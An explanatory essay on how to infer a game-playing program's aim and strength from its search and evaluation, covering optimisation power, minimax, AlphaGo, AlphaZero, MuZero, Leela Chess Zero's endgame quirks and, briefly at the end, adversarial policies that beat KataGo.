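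A program can have a recognisable style and still be instrumentally efficient. Many positions contain several equally good moves, and the program has to choose one. Suppose an attacking move and a quiet move both win. If UberTal plays the attacking one 90% of the time and UberPetrosian plays the quiet one 90% of the time, the expert can tell them apart, but neither program chooses a worse move. The style becomes a weakness only if the program follows it when another move is better, for instance if UberTal attacks even when the quiet move is the only one that wins. An expert who could predict such a mistake would know a better move than the program's.

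The example counts against a literal reading of the time-machine comparison. An observer who knows only that both moves win would give each a 50% chance of being the time machine's choice, but someone familiar with UberTal would give the attacking move a 90% chance of being UberTal's. So Yudkowsky's claim that the two sets of probabilities should be the same is too strong. An observer may be able to predict a good deal about an efficient agent's choices, as long as this doesn't help them find better ones.

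### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

Many processes have unpredictable steps but a predictable end, and most of them have nothing to do with goals. Nobody can predict each toss of a fair coin, but 1,000 tosses have about a 95% chance of producing between 469 and 531 heads. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave pinball as an example of a predictable outcome that requires no intelligence. Nobody can easily calculate the ball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows that gravity will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

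Another reader gave a good answer, using a simplified machine in which the ball falls left or right at each of a number of points. Someone who knows the probabilities at every point can work out from them alone that the ball will reach the bottom. The number of heads in a series of coin tosses can be predicted in the same way. If a random device replaced the coin and matched an observer's probability for each toss, just as RandomBlue matches the amateur's probability for each move, the number of heads would be about the same. A device that replaced Kasparov in this way would get much worse results than he does. To predict that Kasparov will win, the observer also has to know that he is trying to win.

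Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes that it makes sense to describe a system as optimising for something when people can disturb it so much that they can no longer predict its next steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final result. If a coin always lands heads, there is no need to say that it wants to land heads. A ball rolling downhill will still reach the bottom if someone nudges it sideways, but a low wall will stop it, even though a short climb would let it roll much further down. A driver who finds the road to the airport closed will turn round and drive in the opposite direction for a while if that is the quickest way to get there.

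A thermostat also passes a test of this kind. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are inside. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* used this example to argue that there is nothing strange about Kasparov or the driver. The reader wrote that each result is predictable because the system chooses its actions to produce it, whatever the circumstances. That fairly describes all three, but a simple thermostat only compares the present temperature with the setting and forecasts nothing. A result that survives disturbance is therefore evidence that something is correcting for the disturbance, but it doesn't show whether the system looks ahead.

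Another way to separate optimisation from chance is to ask how unlikely the result would have been by chance. *Measuring Optimization Power* counts the possible outcomes that the agent's preferences rank at least as high as the one it achieved, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. The *optimisation power*, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of this fraction. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent achieves the second best of eight outcomes, so the fraction is 2/8 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. A fraction of one in a million gives about 20 bits.

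By this measure, getting between 469 and 531 heads in 1,000 tosses takes almost no optimisation, about 0.07 bits, because chance alone does it 95% of the time. Getting through 40 moves of chess without a losing one takes about 6 bits, because RandomBlue managed it 1.5% of the time. That figure is relative to the amateur's guesses, and it would be far higher relative to random legal moves.

The measure depends heavily on what the result is compared with. A pinball landing in one small hole looks like an achievement if every spot on the table counts as equally likely, but it counts for almost nothing given how balls normally roll down a sloping table. The measure also needs a goal to start from, and it is easy to invent one afterwards. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so after any 30 tosses somebody could claim that a mind had wanted exactly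 that sequence. Yudkowsky guards against this by accepting a goal only if assuming it improves predictions enough to outweigh the added complexity. Evidence from an agent's design also helps, because people who have read Deep Blue's program can name its goal before the game begins.

### When the observer knows the best move

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, suggests estimating an observer's surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence between observer and agent. This rule of thumb fails for noughts and crosses, however large the gap. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* makes an exception for domains that have an optimal strategy which the observer knows. An adult who has learned noughts and crosses can list the moves that hold the draw, and will be unsure only which of them a perfect player will choose. They can also predict the result, but only because they can follow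 every line to its end. If the other player makes a move that isn't on the list, the adult can tell that it is a mistake and has no reason to suspect hidden brilliance.

The same thing happens in larger games once the observer has better tools. By 2008, a program could play provably correct draughts from the starting position, so anyone with a copy could look up the right move. Abram Demski's *Vingean Agency* (2022) describes a spectrum of cases. At one end, the agent knows everything the observer knows and more, so the observer can predict it only by asking what would serve its goals. At the other end, the agent is so simple that the observer can predict everything it does, and talking about its goals adds nothing. Demski says that he understands how ants find the food in his house, but that it is usually easier to assume they just find it.

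Efficiency and Vingean uncertainty therefore depend on both the agent and the observer. Deep Blue's goal was still to win even after later computers could reproduce its moves.

### Strength and obstacles

A program that is trying to win will not necessarily succeed. Yampolskiy writes that Deep Blue's developers could foresee only that the machine would do whatever it could to win, "and win it did." But Deep Blue had also tried to win in 1996, and it lost. Predicting success also requires a premise about *power*, that the agent's search is strong enough to overcome the obstacles it faces.

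In chess, people can put numbers on this. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player who expects to score 40% against an opponent rated 2400 must be rated about 2330, as a boastful amateur learns in Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. If Kasparov were rated 100 points above Mr. G, he could expect to score 64%, so believing that he is the better player would be a poor reason to bet heavily on a single game.

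When the rating gap is larger, the result is close to certain. The essay on Stockfish puts the engine's rating at 3700 and the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. The formula turns this difference into an expected score of 99%, or odds of about 100 to 1. According to the essay, Carlsen's one point in 100 games would almost certainly come from two draws. The 99% figure is theoretical, since engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines. But a game against a person also suggests that the gap is large. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after starting two pawns down.

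Elo ratings are behavioural evidence. Someone who has read Deep Blue's code knows its goal and can see that such a fast search should make it strong, but could not have predicted from this how it would fare against Kasparov. Estimates of a program's strength are much more reliable once it has played many games against opponents of known ability.

The estimate also has to account for the task. Stockfish would easily beat Carlsen, but it can expect to score only 50% against another copy of itself, and it can never win with just a king. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* arranged games by how much intelligence can affect the result, from fair roulette through blackjack to chess and Go. A superintelligent roulette player that could only place bets might have winning as its goal, just as a chess program does, but thinking would not improve its odds on the next spin.

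## How search and evaluation together show what a program is trying to do

Someone who has read a program's design, and wants to argue that it will try to win and then that it will succeed, needs five premises:

1. *Selection:* the program chooses its actions by comparing their predicted consequences.
2. *Evaluation:* the score it gives to those consequences tracks the supposed goal.
3. *Prediction:* its forecasts are accurate.
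4. *Control:* nothing overrides the choice.
5. *Power:* the search is strong enough to succeed against the obstacles it faces.

A program's selection, evaluation and control are enough to support the claim that it is trying for a particular result. A program that compares futures, scores them by its chances of winning and then makes the best-scoring move is trying to win, even if it plays badly. To claim that it will get the result, we also need to know that it predicts accurately and has enough power. A chess program with a mistake in its castling rule would still be trying to win, but it would sometimes plan on a move that the arbiter wouldn't allow. Deep Blue had the correct rules in 1996 but lost to Kasparov because it wasn't strong enough.

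A program's aim depends a little on its predictions. Suppose someone scrambled the connection between a program and its board, so that the move played was always different from the one it chose. The program would still compare positions, but those positions would have nothing to do with the game in progress, and it would be odd to say that it was trying to win that game. The predictions can be quite inaccurate, but they have to be good enough to connect the score to the real board.

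Control is easy to overlook because the override often lies outside the search. Silver, Huang and colleagues explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) that AlphaGo resigned when it put its chance of winning below 10%. The team had added this as a separate rule. Resigning makes a loss certain, so it could never score better in a search than playing on. Someone who knew only AlphaGo's search and evaluation would therefore have wrongly expected it to play every lost game to the end.

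Other programs bypass the search at the start of the game. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the 2016 version of Stockfish took its first moves from a carefully tuned opening book. Those moves presumably serve the same goal, since the people who tuned the book wanted the program to win, but the program didn't find them by comparing possible continuations. An override inside a neural network is harder to spot. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports positions where a chess network's middle layers favoured the winning move but its last layers replaced it.

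### Playing to lose

Suppose White's program can make move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the resulting positions in pawns, from White's side. After move A the score is +1 or −2, depending on the reply, and after move B it is +4 or +2. Minimax gives each move the lower of its two scores, on the assumption that Black will choose the reply that is worse for White. A is therefore worth −2 and B is worth +2, so the program plays B.

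Now suppose someone puts a minus sign in front of the evaluation function and changes nothing else. The positions after A score −1 or +2, and those after B score −4 or −2. Taking the lower score each time makes A worth −1 and B worth −4, so the program plays A. The search works as before, but the program now plays to lose, and faster chips would make it better at losing.

The search is therefore evidence that the program has an aim, and the evaluation function shows which aim it is. The search is evidence of an aim only if the function gives different scores to different positions, since otherwise the search would have no basis for choosing between them.

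The reversed program also misjudges its opponent. Minimax assumes that the opponent will work against the program's goal, so after move A the program predicts that Black will choose the reply that leaves White a pawn ahead. Any normal opponent would choose the other reply and put White two pawns behind, which is what the program is trying to achieve. It therefore succeeds more easily than it predicted. So a program can succeed without predicting accurately, at least when its errors are pessimistic.

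A single move may not distinguish the two programs. If the numbers are instead +3 or −1 after A and +1 or 0 after B, as in the example of Deep Blue's method, the original program again plays B. The reversed program also plays B, because for it A is worth −3 and B is worth −1. B is the cautious choice for either program because its worst outcome is less bad. An observer could not tell from this move alone whether the program was trying to win or to lose, but could tell by reading the evaluation function.

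### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax with a hand-written evaluation function worked for chess but not for Go. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves rather than 80. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn about the game themselves. AlphaGo used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which follows promising lines of play much further than other lines.

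The program builds its tree by running *simulations*. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position, scores the place where the line ends and updates the program's records. For every move *a* from every position *s* in the tree, the program keeps three numbers. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is their average result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy network gives the move. One simulation in AlphaGo goes like this:

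1. Starting from the position on the board, the program moves down the tree, choosing a move at each position by the rule below, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. If enough simulations have reached the position there, the program adds it to the tree. The policy network then supplies a probability for each legal move.
3. The program scores the position in two ways. The value network estimates the result, and a fast, crude policy plays the game out to the end, which is called a *rollout*. The position's score is the average of the two. If the value network outputs 0.4 but the rollout ends in a loss, the score is (0.4 − 1)/2, or −0.3.
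4. The program goes back up the line, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new score in its average.

The rule in the first step is to choose the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* *P*(*s*, *a*) √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

where *N*(*s*) is the total number of visits to all the moves from *s*, and *c* is a constant that AlphaGo's designers set to 5. The first term measures how well the move has done so far. The rest is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. Results count from the side of whoever is to move, so the rule looks for good replies by the opponent too.

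Suppose a position has three legal moves and the program has run 100 simulations from it, so √*N*(*s*) is 10:

| Move | Average result | Policy probability | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

For move C, the bonus is 5 × 0.10 × 10 / 6, or 0.83. The next simulation goes to C, even though it has the worst average, because the search has rarely visited it. If C's average stays at 0.15 after that visit, its total drops to 0.87 and the following simulation goes to B.

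When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Here that would be A, even though B has the better average. Silver, Huang and colleagues chose visits because outliers affect visit counts less than averages. In matches, AlphaGo searched for longer if the most-visited move did not have the best average, as in this example. If the averages stayed the same, B would overtake A in visits after a few thousand simulations.

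The search uses averages where minimax would take the lowest score. In the tree where move A led to +1 or −2, minimax gave A a value of −2. If 90% of the simulations through A went to Black's better reply, the average would be −1.7. As the search continues, it sends a growing share of simulations to that reply, so the average approaches −2. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks because it cancels out many of their errors, whereas minimax passes the largest errors up the tree.

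Monte Carlo tree search satisfies the selection premise, but less directly than minimax does. Its visit counts depend partly on forecast results and partly on the probabilities the policy network initially assigns to moves. These probabilities dominate after a handful of simulations, but the forecast results outweigh them after many thousands. The more the program searches, the more confidently someone can therefore infer its aim from its evaluation.

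### What each part of AlphaGo shows

Nobody can read AlphaGo's value network as Campbell could read Deep Blue's evaluation function, so the case for the evaluation premise has to rest on how DeepMind trained the network. DeepMind used about 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. For each position, training pushed the network's output towards +1 if the player to move went on to win and towards −1 if that player lost.

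This target ignores the margin of victory, so it doesn't train a program to favor winning by 50 points over winning by half a point. AlphaGo's 2.5-point win in the first formal game of its 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui therefore doesn't show that the game was close.

DeepMind trained the value network to predict who would win from a given position if one of AlphaGo's own policy networks played both sides, because nobody can calculate the result of perfect play in Go. Its estimate can therefore be wrong about who is really winning. Rollouts continue to the end of the game, where the program scores the result by the rules, but the moves are chosen by a weak player, the fast policy. It matched expert players' moves only 24% of the time, but took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network.

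The policy network used in AlphaGo's search is much weaker evidence of the program's aim. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of strong players on an online Go server, and it got 57% of unseen moves right. Those players were presumably trying to win, but the network learned their moves rather than their goal.

If someone reversed the sign of the value network's output and of the rollout results but left the policy network alone, the search would at first look mostly at sound moves, because the policy network proposes those. These moves would score badly, and the search would gradually turn to moves that lose. With enough simulations, the program would play to lose, though with only a few it would probably still play quite decent Go. The evaluation therefore supplies the program's aim, while the policy network affects how soon that aim shows in its play by guiding which moves the search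 examines first.

### Whether AlphaGo is really a consequentialist

Arbital counts a chess program that searches far ahead as a consequentialist, and AlphaGo seems to qualify for the same reason. But a reader of the AlphaGo paper wrote on an online forum that they were startled by how much the program depended on its policy network. The reader thought of that network as a set of habits, since it matches patterns and doesn't try to achieve anything. If AlphaGo shows the power of reasoning about consequences, why did adding a set of habits make it play so much better?

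The puzzle comes from an *ablation*, an experiment in which researchers remove parts of a system to see how much each contributes. Silver and colleagues gave every version five seconds a move on the same machine. When they removed the policy network, a much smaller policy based on local patterns took over its role in the search. They measured playing strength on the Elo scale:

| Version | Rating |
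|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Small policy, value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Small policy and value network | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |
| Small policy and rollouts | 1,457 |

Replacing the policy network lowered the program's rating by 813 points, more than removing either form of evaluation did. In direct games, the policy network alone, playing its moves without looking ahead, won 48% against the version that searched with the value network, rollouts and the small policy. The ratings, which combine results against many opponents, imply a win rate of about 4%. With so few direct games, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 65%, but even 33% is far above 4%.

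One obvious explanation is that the policy network narrows the search. A Go board has 361 points, so scoring every move with the value network could take hundreds of evaluations for a single position, while the policy network rates all the moves at once. The reduction grows with depth. Considering 250 moves in each position produces more than 15 million lines after three moves, while considering five produces 125.

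On this explanation, the policy network mostly saves time. In theory, Monte Carlo tree search converges on perfect play as the number of simulations grows, so the policy network affects how soon the search finds the best move, not which move is best. One forum commenter guessed that AlphaGo would play better without the large policy network if it could search about 40 times as much. The ablation can't settle this because every version had the same five seconds per move.

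Another reply pointed out that a move can be worth exploring even when it isn't worth playing. Suppose a sacrifice has a 10% chance of being brilliant, with a value of +0.8, and a 90% chance of being a blunder, with a value of −0.6. Its average value is −0.46, so a player who had to decide at once should prefer a quiet move worth +0.1. But if searching first reveals whether the sacrifice works, the player can make it when it does and play the quiet move when it doesn't, for an average value of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. A guide that proposed only the moves with the best average value would miss the sacrifice.

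DeepMind's results give this some support. The team trained a copy of the first policy network further through reinforcement learning, and this second network won more than 80% of its games against the first. Yet AlphaGo played better when the first network guided its search. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

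In the 2016 AlphaGo, the search's policy network learned only from human moves. The reinforcement-learning network contributed to the finished program by playing the games from which the value network learned. The reader who asked the question mistakenly thought that DeepMind had trained the policy network on human games and then trained it to imitate the reinforcement-learning network. A reply on the forum also wrongly said that the policy network was trained to predict how much the search would explore each move, which is true of AlphaGo's successors.

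The ablation shows that good habits guide a search much better than poor ones. It doesn't compare reasoning about consequences with and without habits, because the small policy was also a set of habits, similar to the rollout policy, which DeepMind had trained on human games. Removing the search altogether lowered the rating by 1,373 points, more than replacing the policy network did.

AlphaGo is a consequentialist in Arbital's sense because it compares the predicted results of moves and can reject a move that the policy network favoured on the basis of those results. But the policy network's learned preferences strongly influence which consequences it examines. Arbital says that a more capable machine might have to choose even its thoughts by their consequences. AlphaGo does this to some extent, since it runs more simulations of lines of play that have gone well, but it never predicts whether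 thinking about a particular move would be useful.

Arbital also argues that an AI that imitates a human doing consequentialist reasoning must represent that reasoning internally. This may be true of a perfect imitator, but a network that predicts 57% of expert moves could have learned many patterns instead, and neither its accuracy nor its playing strength shows which it learned.

### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

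DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network with two outputs, an estimate of the game's result and a probability for each move. This network replaced both of AlphaGo's large networks, and the search no longer needed rollouts. The network started with random weights and improved by playing against itself, using the search to choose every move.

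After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce a quantity that is essentially

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

where *z* is the actual result, *v* is the network's estimate of it, *p*(*a*) is its probability for move *a*, and *π*(*a*) is the probability that the search gave that move, based on its share of the visits. The first term is small when the network predicts the result correctly. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from.

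AlphaGo Zero's policy output is therefore a different kind of evidence from AlphaGo's policy network, which learned from moves people had played. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the moves favoured by the program's own searches for a win, so its move preferences do reflect the program's aim. However, it played much worse without search. Silver and colleagues rated the final network at 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, and at 5,185 when it searched for five seconds.

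AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, using the same search and almost identical settings. *Learning to Play* calls it surprising that one architecture could master all three. Because the same search procedure works equally well for capturing territory and for checkmating a king, we cannot tell from the search alone which of these a program is trying to do.

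AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. A win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the value output was trained to predict these scores. If someone had swapped +1 and −1 before training, the value estimates, move probabilities and search would all have come to favour losing. Changing the sign after training would be a much less thorough reversal, because the program would keep move probabilities suited to winning.

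We can also infer how AlphaZero should treat risk from how it scores results. With a win worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, it should give up a certain draw for a gamble between winning and losing whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. A trainer who wanted a more cautious player could score a draw as +0.5, which would raise that threshold to 75%.

AlphaZero's power is easy to misjudge from its design if one looks only at search speed. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, but in a match of 100 games at a minute a move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues attribute this to its network, which concentrated the search on the most promising lines.

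### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero predicted board positions correctly because programmers had given it the rules. Programmers can't write down the rules for most activities. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of how the game works and uses that model to search.

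The model has three parts. The *representation function* turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or recent images from a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a new hidden state and a predicted reward. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a probability for each action, much like AlphaZero's network. To look three moves ahead, the search applies the dynamics function three times. It then scores the result, updates its averages and eventually picks an action according to the visit counts.

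During training, MuZero runs its model through five consecutive actions from a real game. It then adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards and values come closer to what really happened and the predicted probabilities come closer to those of the search. A hidden state doesn't have to contain a picture of the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the program can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning."

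MuZero's imagined games can therefore break the rules. The program receives a list of legal moves for the actual position but not for the positions it imagines. It learns not to consider illegal moves because they never occur in its training games. Its search can continue past checkmate, since nothing in the tree marks the end of the game. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result after that point.

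The selection premise is as secure for MuZero as for AlphaZero, because DeepMind wrote the search in both, but MuZero's forecasts are harder to interpret. An engineer puzzled by one of AlphaZero's moves can look at the positions it forecast, whereas for MuZero they would find lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, along with the rewards, values and probabilities that the model predicted from them. The engineer could confirm that MuZero had forecast a good result, but couldn't see which events it had forecast.

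The evaluation premise depends on the rewards. In board games, MuZero received +1, 0 or −1 at the end. In 57 Atari video games, it received rewards during play and had to learn to collect as many as possible. The designers discounted future rewards by multiplying them by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for about 5% as much as an immediate one. Anyone who knows this number can predict that the program will neglect distant rewards in favour of near ones, even in a game they have never seen it play.

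Because MuZero learns its model of the game, the accuracy of its predictions has to be tested separately. In Go, the learned model was as useful as the real rules. MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero, which is given the rules, and it kept improving when the researchers allowed it up to 100 times as much search time per move as in training. In the Atari games, it improved only slightly with more search and stopped improving at about 100 simulations a move. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this is probably because its model of those games was less accurate. Searching further ahead helps little when the predictions no longer match what would really happen. MuZero was still trying to score points in those games, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of the 57.

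Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the trained program with a single simulation for each move, so that it followed its policy output. It still played the Atari games well, and they suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of earlier searches. In this mode the code no longer makes the program compare possible futures before it acts, but an observer who saw only its scores would have little reason to suspect this.

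## Whether the evaluation measures the goal it is named for

The evaluation premise says that a program's score tracks the goal people suppose it has. But people use the word "goal" for at least four things:

1. the *intended goal*, which is what the designers want from the program;
2. the *objective*, which is what the code rewards;
3. the *learned evaluation*, which is what the trained network scores highly;
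4. the *result*, which is what the program actually brings about.

For AlphaGo, the evaluation and the goal were nearly the same. DeepMind wanted a program that could beat the best human players. The objective was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value network learned to estimate that number, and the program won most of its games. But the designers first trained the policy network to match human moves rather than to win, then used reinforcement learning to adjust it towards what Silver, Huang and colleagues called "the correct goal of winning games."

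When a search stops before the end of the game, the evaluation both defines the program's goal and forecasts how likely the program is to reach it. Scoring a win as +1 is part of defining the goal, so it cannot be inaccurate. Scoring an unfinished position as +0.4 is a forecast, equivalent to a 70% chance of winning in a game without draws, and it can be badly wrong. So when a program moves toward a bad position, it may have a goal other than winning, or it may have misjudged how to win.

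### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the previous decade, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Demis Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, recorded the five games in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo won the first three, although the experts often couldn't tell who was ahead. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes the second game as very even throughout, yet Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned.

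AlphaGo's objective, which counts only wins, helps to explain this. Suppose one move wins by 20.5 points 85% of the time, another wins by half a point 95% of the time, and each loses by 5.5 points the rest of the time. The first move's average margin is 16.6 points and the second's is 0.2. A program with AlphaGo's objective should still choose the second, even though it leaves the board looking almost level.

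Yudkowsky wrote his essay on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. He suspected that Lee's chances had been shrinking steadily because Lee was giving up winning chances he couldn't see in order to protect visible territory. Professionals had taken some of AlphaGo's moves for mistakes. Yudkowsky laughed at this because he thought AlphaGo was instrumentally efficient relative to them.

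Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half, but at move 78 Lee played a wedge in the middle of the board that commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo thought it was doing well at move 79 and realised its mistake only at move 87. He explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network. According to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), that output was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87.

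The estimate may have been reasonable until AlphaGo replied to move 78. Garlock (2016) reported in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, reviewed the game and became convinced that move 78 didn't work. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed the game with KataGo, a later program, and found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. A contributor to the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* noted that if move 78 had no good answer, AlphaGo must have gone wrong earlier. If Redmond was right, AlphaGo's search failed to find the correct reply, and the value network then overrated the position for several moves.

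DeepMind's team couldn't identify the cause of the error from the design alone. They were still trying to understand it the next day and went through the key points with Redmond. In June, team member Aja Huang said in a talk that the policy network had not guided the search to the right continuation. By then the team had corrected the weakness, and the program kept its lead after move 78.

After AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances dropped, it began to play moves that made little sense. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf (2016) cites moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily answer and that only made AlphaGo's position worse. Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, attributes these moves to how Monte Carlo tree search averages results. Suppose a solid move gives AlphaGo a 5% chance of winning, while a threat wins outright if Lee ignores it but leaves only a 3% chance if he answers.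 If Lee ignores the threat in 10% of the simulations, its average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 3%, or 12.7%. The search therefore rates the threat above the solid move, even though a professional will certainly answer it and leave AlphaGo with the 3% chance. Kierulf suggests using minimax for such threats.

An evaluation that counted points would have penalized these threats for the points they lost. AlphaGo's evaluation didn't count points, so once it predicted a loss, AlphaGo could give up points for the slightest apparent chance of winning. SmartGo avoids this by treating the score as closer than it is. It then plays sensible moves that would lose by a few points but let it take advantage of an opponent's mistake. Kierulf doubted that this would work for AlphaGo, because its value network had learned who was winning but not by how much.

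Lee resigned the fifth game after 280 moves. AlphaGo had made another apparent mistake early on and was only a couple of points ahead at the end, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo completes match 4-1 up*.

After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated it. He wrote that the games might have looked even because of a quirk of the Monte Carlo method rather than because AlphaGo was playing efficiently. He thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs," and that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few really were stupid. His original advice to distrust human criticism of AlphaGo's moves would have been right for much of the match but wrong about move 79.

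### The horizon effect

A search can also go wrong when its evaluation is sensible. Suppose a chess program looks four plies ahead, and its opponent can trap a bishop on the second ply and capture it on the fourth. A bishop is worth about three pawns, so every quiet move scores −3. The program can also push a pawn to attack the opponent's queen, which will take the pawn. That exchange uses up two plies, so the bishop now falls on the sixth ply, beyond the search. The line scores −1, so the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn, it may give up another pawn for the same reason, and eventually it loses the bishop as well.

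Chess programmers call this the *horizon effect*. The program correctly scored losing one pawn as better than losing a bishop, and it calculated exactly where every piece would stand after four plies, but its search stopped too soon. An observer who knew the search depth could predict this kind of mistake, while one who saw only the moves might conclude that the program didn't value pawns.

Deep Blue searched forcing lines further, which pushes the horizon back but doesn't remove it. Stockfish still overrates fortresses when the fifty-move draw is too far ahead for its search to reach. AlphaGo's empty threats resemble the horizon effect, but in Kierulf's account the search did find Lee's refutation, then averaged it with lines in which Lee overlooked the threat.

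### Leela's aimless endgames

Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, had a reputation for playing aimlessly in winning endgames. Its developers called this "shuffling," and a user in the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length* called it "trolling."

The objective made this likely, because a win counted as +1 whether it took ten moves or a hundred. With a king and queen against a bare king, almost any move that keeps the queen safe also keeps the win, so nearly all such moves score close to +1. The score does not favour progress until the fifty-move rule threatens to turn the win into a draw. A bug may also have contributed. *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018) quotes a user who wrote that a bug had affected the fifty-move rule through almost all of the training of the version then playing.

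A program can evaluate positions very accurately and still play aimlessly. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) tested a later version of Leela on endgames whose exact results are recorded in *tablebases*, or databases of perfect play. A move counted as a mistake only if it changed the result, for example from a win to a draw. In about 20.6 million positions with four pieces, a strong network made 47,581 mistakes when it played without search. With 400 simulations a move it made 714, or about one in 29,000 positions. With three pieces it made none. These figures don't show how directly Leela won, because any winning move counted as correct, however slow. The paper does not settle how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule.

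The remaining mistakes show how a wrong estimate can lead a search to the wrong move. In one position, White had a king and a pawn one step from promotion against a king and a rook. Two king moves won and a third drew, but the network gave the drawing move a value of 0.91 and the higher-scoring winning move 0.85. The search ranked the drawing move first until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

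Adding perfect information made some of Leela's play worse. *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (crem, 2018) describes a version that could look up whether a position was a win in a tablebase, but only immediately after a capture or pawn move. With seven pieces on the board and a 99% chance of winning, Leela might give up material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, and that therefore scored 100%. It then had to find the winning moves by itself, and it sometimes drew or even lost. The 100% score was correct for a perfect player but overstated Leela's own chance of winning.

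In 2020, the developers introduced a network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) says they hoped it would lead the search to shorter wins and reduce shuffling. The user who complained of trolling reported that the new output reduced the trolling without any apparent gain in playing strength. One would expect this if Leela had usually been winning those games anyway.

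Too strong a preference for short games can also distort a program's aim. With MuZero's discount of 0.997 a step, a certain win 100 steps away is worth only 0.74. An 80% chance of winning in ten steps, with a draw otherwise, is worth 0.78, so the program would give up the certain win for a chance at a faster one. For a 2021 match against Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero's settings limited the effect of the moves-left prediction to 0.1, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is +1.

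Leela therefore shuffled mainly because its objective differed from the intended goal. The developers wanted it to win efficiently but rewarded it only for winning. The tablebase mistakes occurred because the evaluation differed from the result. Positions that the evaluation scored as certain wins were not certain wins for Leela.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by AlphaZero's method and is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs usually won, even though human amateurs could beat them.

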